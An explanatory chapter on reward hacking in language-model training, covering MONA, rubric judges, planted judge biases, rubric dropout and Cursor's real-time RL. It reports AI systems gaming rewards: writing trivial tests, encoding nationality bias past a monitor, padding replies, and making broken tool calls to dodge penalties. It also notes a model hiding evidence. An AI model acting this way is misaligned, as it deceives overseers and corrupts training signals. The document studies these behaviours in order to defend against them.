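Some reward gaming takes several steps and is harder to spot because each step looks harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as gaming that needs at least two steps to earn the high score, where no single step would earn it alone. The paper's remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

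Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent at step i toward the action that maximises

r(i) + E[r(i+1) + r(i+2) + … + r(T)]

where r(i) is the reward for that step and T is the last step. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

r(i) + a(i)

The score a(i) is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer scores each action without seeing its results, and the algorithm updates the policy as if that step were the whole episode. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

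Suppose the shop agent handles a warranty claim in two steps. It writes a case note, then decides the claim using only that note. A judge scores the note for accuracy, and a program scores the decision for consistency with the note.

| Case note | Score for the note | Score for the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with the awkward facts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Accurate, but omits the awkward facts | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

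Ordinary training favours the selective note because it makes the later decision easy to get "right". MONA favours the complete note, which scores 0.8 against 0.7 for the selective one. Both methods use the same step scores, so scoring the steps was not enough to prevent the hack. The difference is that ordinary training also passes the later reward back to the earlier step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower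 on a hidden set of good ones.

In another setting, the model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat 0.4 by learning to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality barely affected its results.

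In the remaining setting, the agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With a perfect overseer, MONA taught it to push in only one.

All three settings were designed to elicit reward hacking, so they are good tests of the mechanism but poor evidence of how often it matters in practice. The mechanism stopped working when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and the gaming returned. A shop that scored each reply by playing out the rest of the conversation with a simulated customer would run the same risk.

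MONA also leaves single-step gaming untouched. A reply that flatters the judge still earns a high score at once.

### What foresight costs

MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and some of the lost reward would have come from better performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring the move before seeing how the game went would probably have given it a low score.

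In theory, the loss can be small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the results an expert would expect to get from that point on, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is.

Real approval is less accurate, and a small follow-up suggests that this matters a great deal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the published data for the box-pushing task that ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. It then replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. The best of these also produced no hacking, but its agent was too unreliable to be useful. It did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. The runs were short pilots, and the agent seems not to have finished learning.

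Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect reward hacking and patch it. That assumption is weaker now that GPT-5.6 Sol has tried to hide evidence. With MONA, the shop would lose little by forgoing surprising strategies, since its agent's best moves are unlikely to baffle an experienced manager, but it would be difficult to get approval scores good enough for the agent to learn from.

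### Paying for means as if they were ends

Approval is a payment for progress, and in ordinary training such payments can be dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward mixes up two quantities. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself. Its value also counts the rewards that the agent can expect to reach from there. In chess, winning has reward, while keeping the queen has only value. They say that a proxy conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

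(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives an example with three states. Applied to a shop, the states are that the customer has no problem, has an open problem, or has just had a problem solved. The owner values these states at 0, −1 and M. Each turn, the agent can try to move to the next state or stay put. Moving from the first state succeeds only with a small probability ε, because problems are rare. Moving from the second always succeeds, and the third always leads back to the first.

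Now let the proxy be correct except that it pays M/20 for the open problem, as credit for being on the way to a solution. With M = 20 and ε = 0.02, the average rewards per turn are:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Reach the open problem and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that always moves on spends 96% of its time waiting for the next problem, so it rarely collects the big reward. Keeping the problem open earns one point every turn. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst possible one for the owner. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. In this example, however, the error is harmless if ε is above 1/19.

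The proof covers only this toy case, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in useful but unpleasant ones. A shop agent that earned a point for every helpful follow-up question would face both conditions. A customer whose problem is solved may not write again for months, while one with an open problem will answer another question. Real conversations end, so the agent couldn't stall forever, but it could prolong them.

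A reward learned from people's choices can go wrong in the same way. People comparing two clips of an agent at work tend to prefer the one that ends nearer the goal, and the standard method of learning rewards treats that preference as reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key. The agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy describes a remedy that models people's choices as depending on both quantities and learns each separately.

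MONA avoids this problem, even though its approval scores are estimates of value, because it never adds the scores up across turns. In the example above, an open problem has a value of 18.3 and a solved one 19.6, measured from the state with no problem. An agent that collects these values every turn does best by leaving the problem open. An agent that looks only at its next step compares 19.6 with 18.3 and solves the problem. The gap is small, though, so an overseer whose forecasts are off by a couple of points could easily score the open problem higher.

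### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer will write the reward with particular situations in mind, and the agent will meet others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, so when it comes across lava, the written reward gives it no sensible guidance.

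They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it works, by her true standards, in the training setting:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here k represents how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Because there was no lava in training, a true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same training behaviour. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for one over the other, and the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before. It samples many plausible true rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across them.

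In simulated grids where 5% of the test squares were lava, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no sensor reading labelled "lava". It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had already sorted every square into a known type. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer instead. The method requires the agent to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that it also assumes we know which rewards the designer could have written. Neither requirement is realistic for a language model in open conversation.

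The idea is still useful when a person writes the specification. Suppose the owner had only boots and clothing in mind, and the shop starts selling avalanche transceivers. A previously harmless reward for confident recommendations is now dangerous, so the specification should list the situations it was written for and tell the agent to ask for help outside them. The owner doesn't need a single formula to cover all these situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a robot's designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. Similarly, the owner could write separate notes on complaints, sizing and late deliveries, then check them for conflicts.

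### A specification for the shop agent

**Goal.** Customers get kit that suits them at a price they think fair, have their problems solved with little effort, and are glad to buy again within the year. The shop makes a profit after returns and refunds. Support staff receive the cases that need a person, with an accurate note on each.

The agent handles questions and complaints about footwear, clothing, orders and deliveries. For anything else, including safety equipment and injuries, it tells the customer that it is passing the case to a colleague.

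**Qualities.**

| The shop wants | A program can check now | A judge can assess now | Shows only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound product advice | Size, price, stock and listed features match the database | The product suits the use that the customer described | Returns and reports of faults |
| Fair refunds | Right order, right amount, within policy | Reasonable given the customer's account | Repeat claims; growth in doubtful ones |
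| Problems solved | Refunds and orders went through | The reply deals with everything she asked | She writes again about the same problem |
| A free choice | Any discount or deadline is real | No pressure; mentions a cheaper product if it would do | Cancellations and repeat purchases |
| Good handovers | The note includes the order number and the request | The note includes facts that weaken the customer's case or the shop's | Staff have to ask her again |

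The agent **must never** reveal another customer's data, invent a guarantee, deny a legal right to return goods, or edit any record used to compute the reward. Programs and access permissions should block these actions wherever possible, and a judge should look for the ones that occur in free text.

The reward does not depend on reply length, the number of questions asked or links sent, or time spent in conversation. These are at most means to the goal, and an agent could increase them without limit.

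The judge scores each step from the records available at that moment, before seeing the customer's reply. The owner leaves late results out of the reward at first and uses them to check whether high-scoring conversations turned out well. The owner sets the weights later, when combining the signals.

A judge has to assess much of what makes a reply good rather than merely correct, so the specification's usefulness depends on how consistently the judge can apply it over thousands of replies.

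## Rubrics scored by a language model

A rubric turns the shop's specification into a weighted list of criteria that a judge model can apply to one reply at a time. The judge reads the customer's message, the agent's reply and the list, and marks each criterion as met or not met. A program then combines the marks into the reward.

### From marks to a reward

Some criteria describe things a reply should contain and have positive weights. Others describe faults and have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds like this:

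reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Negative weights count by their size, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the customer with the leaking boots has four criteria of the form "contains X", each with weight 2, and a penalty of weight 1 for a false claim. The agent drafts two replies. The sound reply refunds the old pair and recommends waterproof boots in the size she last ordered. The padded reply meets all four criteria but invents a two-year guarantee.

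| Criterion | Weight | Sound reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a waterproof boot that is in stock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains the refund | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives general sizing advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Includes care instructions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes a false claim | −1 | 1 (avoided) | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **5/9** | **8/9** |

The judge has marked both replies correctly, but the worse one scores higher. Training will therefore reinforce both the padding and the invented guarantee. The padded reply gains 4 points from sizing and care, so the sound one scores higher only if the penalty is more than 4 points.

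### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write rubrics by hand, but this takes a lot of work. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. To reduce this work, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer for each.

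Gunjal and colleagues wanted every rubric to reflect expert knowledge, cover several sides of quality including common mistakes, weight the criteria by importance, and contain only items that a judge could mark in isolation. The model labelled each item essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). The rubrics averaged 7.5 items per question.

They compared two ways of scoring. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the marks, as in the shop example. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced better models overall, and the explicit method's fixed weights were hard to tune. But explicit marks let a shop owner see which criteria the agent scores well on, which helps when checking whether it is gaming the rubric.

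Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against a rubric. The researchers compared this model with one trained on the same judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

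In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
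| Model-written rubric with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model can write a rubric about as useful as a physician's if it has a good answer to work from. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than using question-specific rubrics. For the shop, this suggests collecting the best replies from support staff and generating a rubric from each, instead of using one rubric for all customers.

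These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% gain may come from points that only that judge would award. The gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller. Second, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models struggle to write good pitfall criteria because they have to predict what will go wrong.

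Rubrics can also work alongside verifiable rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone.

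### How a policy learns the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, some of whom worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, examined whether such gains are real. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and on science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI. The strong judge costs much more to run, which partly explains why trainers still use weak ones. Providers' terms of use can also limit the choice of judge.

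The training judge was checked against three reference judges that never influenced training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The training judge and the reference judges scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their rewards had to come from the judges.

A rising reward mixes real improvement with exploitation of the judge. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit:

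exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and all three panel judges reject 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits shows what training is currently teaching and excludes what the model could already do. The true rate is probably higher, because a rejection counts only if all three judges agree.

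| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel unanimously said were missing. Training had helped at first, with the panel's reward rising from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, but then the panel's reward stopped improving while the weak judge's kept climbing. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, confirmed the pattern. With the weak judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With the strong judge, they rose until about step 350 and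 then held steady.

A judge that looks only slightly worse on ordinary answers can fail badly when used for training. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that balances correct passes and correct fails. But the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits over the training runs. Agreement with experts before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be once the agent starts to exploit its mistakes.

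The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and had a language model sort them by cause. Three kinds of error accounted for nearly equal shares.

| Judge's error | Share | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit when only part of a criterion is met | 36.0% | The rubric asks for the refund amount and the date. The reply gives only the amount. |
| Treats something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | The rubric asks the reply to say that the boots are waterproof. It says they are "ideal for Scotland". |
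| Accepts the right topic in place of the exact point | 29.4% | The rubric asks for the returns deadline. The reply says that returns are easy. |

The proportions of each kind of mistake barely changed during training or between the two judges, so the strong judge made the same kinds of mistake less often. Better wording could prevent some of these mistakes. An owner can split "states the refund amount and the date" into two criteria, and can ask for the exact deadline instead of "information about returns".

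### Tracking the policy without a panel

The exploitation rate needs three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference for each token (a word or part of a word):

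gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the weak-judge runs had passed their best point. The later discussion of checks covers how a trainer might use the gap to stop a run.

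The gap measures progress toward answers written to fit the rubric, so if the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap can improve while the answers get worse. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until nearly the end.

### Why a better judge was not enough

To test the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel also rated each model's answers from 1 to 7.

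| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality fell with both judges, but the fall was about twice as large in medicine and five times as large in science with the weak judge as with the strong one.

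The rubrics help explain the result. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. The shop rubric above is similar, with 8 of its 9 points for presence. A person writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could mislead or go off topic.

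During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy also learned to add safety disclaimers, which are easy to write, and went from meeting 25.6% of the criteria that asked for them to meeting 60.4%. Longer answers made more claims, including more false ones, which is the kind of loss one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

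The rubric-free verdict also depends on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those priorities are sensible in medicine, but judges with other instructions might have rated the long answers more favorably.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran each configuration once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. They tested larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, only with the weak judge in medicine, where the exploitation rate rose by a similar amount. The reference judges are also language models, so they could share errors with the training judge. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, because they did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric would remove the problem.

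### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's habits the policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL that removes the doubt by planting a known bias. The training reward is

reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

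where the bonus is 1 if a reply shows the planted feature and 0 if not. If the bonus is for self-praise, a poor reply with a clean score of 0.3 that calls itself excellent gets 0.8, and beats a good reply with 0.6. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to chase the bonus.

They tested four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, using a policy with 4 billion parameters. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

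| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any gaming began. It divides the odds that a successful answer shows the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A low value means the feature mostly appeared in bad answers, and the policy learned to exploit those biases last. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy learns to exploit the bias sooner. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus. In the shop, a judge's bias toward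 apologies might do damage sooner than a bias toward boasting, because many good replies to complaints contain an apology.

Once a policy had found a bias, its use of the favored feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout bias spread more slowly. The policy was also worse at producing the layout when the researchers asked for it, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

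The policy also lost some of its skill by gaming the reward. Training with the clean reward raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

CHERRL gives researchers a way to test detectors of gaming, though it does not fix the gaming itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing only the step, prompt, rubric, reply and score. It found the gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the policy's written reasoning one step at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs. These tests were simpler than real use, because they involved a single planted bias and a real judge has many at once.

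### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If "well organised" earns points on every question at every step, the policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy list. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove that stability by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. All answers to a question share the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

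On average, dropout only shrinks each answer's advantage by a constant factor, which GRPO's rescaling removes. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on how many criteria the advantage comes from. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 2 points, one because of a single criterion worth 2 points and the other because of four criteria worth half a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 1 point on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Learning from a noisy signal is slower, so the policy should pick up tricks that satisfy one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

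They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, only to check the results. Without dropout, the largest model showed the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. On a hard subset of HealthBench, its score from the checking judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%.

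Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on that benchmark, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. The peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so the gain came from a slower decline. On ResearchQA the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. A method that gave more weight to the criteria where answers differed most also did worse than no change, perhaps because it concentrated training on criteria the policy was already learning to game.

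Independent dropout works less well when two criteria ask for nearly the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same trick. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement is absent half the time. This improved the checking judge's score further at every model size. As in the Scale AI study, the researchers ran each condition once and used a language model as the check.

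### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a method called RubricArmor to try to find flaws in a rubric before a policy exploits them. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

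In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a repair to the rubric adds a check on the location.

On pairs of answers where the better one was already known, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best existing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer.

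Policies trained on these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. Their advantage remained when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting, which suggests their responses contained less padding. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge during training. The method also depends on the model that confirms defects, because its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

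Criteria fixed in advance can still miss habits that the policy develops later, so some researchers rewrite rubrics during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite Rezaei and colleagues (2025), who draw new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. If the shop agent started to invent guarantees halfway through a run, the owner could then add a criterion against it. However, rewards from before and after the change would not be comparable, so the owner would need a fixed outside test to see progress. Neither the dropout experiments nor RubricArmor's included a rubric that changed in response to the policy, so it is unclear which approach works better.

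### A judge that looks things up

A judge can penalise a false claim only if it knows that the claim is false. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a judge model to use search and other tools before deciding which of two long answers is better. The judge's own reward has a gate:

reward = verdict + λ × tool use, if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong

With λ = 0.5, a right verdict earns 1, or 1.5 if the judge reached it with suitable tools. A wrong verdict earns 0, however well the judge searched.

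On new test questions similar to its training data, the 7-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer 91% of the time. The best general model that Hu and colleagues tested with tools did so 63% of the time. But a model had written the better answers with a source document and the worse ones without it, so a judge might learn to recognise that difference in the writing. A rival judge without tools improved from 54% to 68% after training on the same pairs, which suggests that this explains some but not all of the result. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward scored 78.5%, barely ahead of a rival's 78.1%.

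Hu and colleagues used the gate to train a judge, but the shop could use a similar gate for its agent. The agent might earn a bonus for checking the order history only if the refund it then makes is within policy. Without the gate, it could collect points for opening records and never solve the problem, the danger that Marklund and colleagues describe.

A gate can also apply to the whole rubric, as in the earlier suggestion that a reply quoting a false price should earn nothing. Here is how the remedies would affect the two replies from the start of this section.

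| Approach | Sound reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge that misses the false claim | 5/9 | 9/9 |
| Strong judge that catches it | 5/9 | 8/9 |
| Dropout of two criteria at random | Wins in 1 of 10 cases | Wins in 9 of 10 cases |
| RubricArmor | 5/9 | 8/9 |
| Penalty raised from 1 to 5 | 9/13 | 8/13 |
| Gate on false claims | 5/9 | 0 |

Only the heavier penalty and the gate give the sound reply the higher score. Dropout fails here because the padded reply scores higher on the full rubric, and randomly omitting criteria seldom reverses that. RubricArmor has no effect because the padded reply already fails one criterion and so does not count as a successful attack. RubricArmor would help if the rubric had no criterion about false claims.

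The gate is the riskier of the two, because one mistaken mark wipes out the whole reward. Even the strong judge in the Scale AI study disagreed with the panel on about 8% of criteria. The shop should gate only on facts that a program or a lookup can check, such as whether a guarantee exists, and score tone and completeness with ordinary weights.

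## Ratings and behaviour of users

A program can check whether the shop offers a two-year guarantee, but the customer knows whether her feet stayed dry in Scotland, which neither a program nor a judge model can find out. Some companies therefore train their agents on users' responses, which they collect by asking for a rating or recording what users do next. These responses come from the people the agent serves and cost little to collect, but they reflect only what users can see when they respond.

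### What customers say and what they do

A rating is a judgment that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a signal that the trainer infers from something the user did for another reason. For example, when a customer writes again about her leaking boots, she wants the problem solved, but the trainer treats her message as a sign that the last reply failed.

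A rating is easy to read, but it comes only from people who choose to give one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude and caution that they may over-represent conversations that went badly. Those ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which reply prompted them. In the shop, a customer might give the agent a low rating for correctly refusing a refund, when her complaint is about the refund policy.

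Behaviour provides data on users who never rate anything, but the trainer has to decide what each action means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The tool records an acceptance if she presses Tab, and a rejection if she edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection when she has only stepped away from her desk, and an acceptance even if she deletes the suggested code a minute later.

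Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses the same kind of signal. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming users typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came from interrupting them less. That is a real benefit, but the acceptance rate alone exaggerates it. A model could push the rate close to 100% by suggesting only the most obvious completions.

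### A new version every five hours

In 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Training on live use avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. Each training cycle has five steps:

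1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Data pipelines convert the records into reward signals, which depend partly on the edits the model makes.
3. The training algorithm calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the updated model on its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions (things the model now does worse).
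5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and starts collecting again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, meaning that users were reacting to the same, or nearly the same, model that the update changes. With older data, training would be more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so training requires large batches.

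Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and do not say whether the percentages are relative. The first two measures also resemble the signals Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that training raised the reward than that it improved the code. An edit can stay in place because nobody examined it.

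A small shop could not detect changes of this size. Suppose 20% of its conversations lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new agent cuts that share by 3.13%, to 19.4%. The shop would need 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.00626², or about 65,000, conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably, by a standard rule of thumb. At 200 conversations a day, the test would take nearly two years.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

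Composer gamed its reward in at least two ways, and both relied on outcomes that the reward failed to penalise.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for those tasks.

Suppose a success gets a reward of +1 and a failure gets −1. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt gets 2p − 1 on average. If training discards examples with broken tool calls, a broken call effectively gets 0, which is better than an honest attempt whenever p is below 50%. At p = 0.3, for example, an honest attempt averages −0.4. Discarding these examples still affects training, because making failed attempts less likely makes everything else more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem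 by counting broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1, a broken call is never better than an honest attempt.

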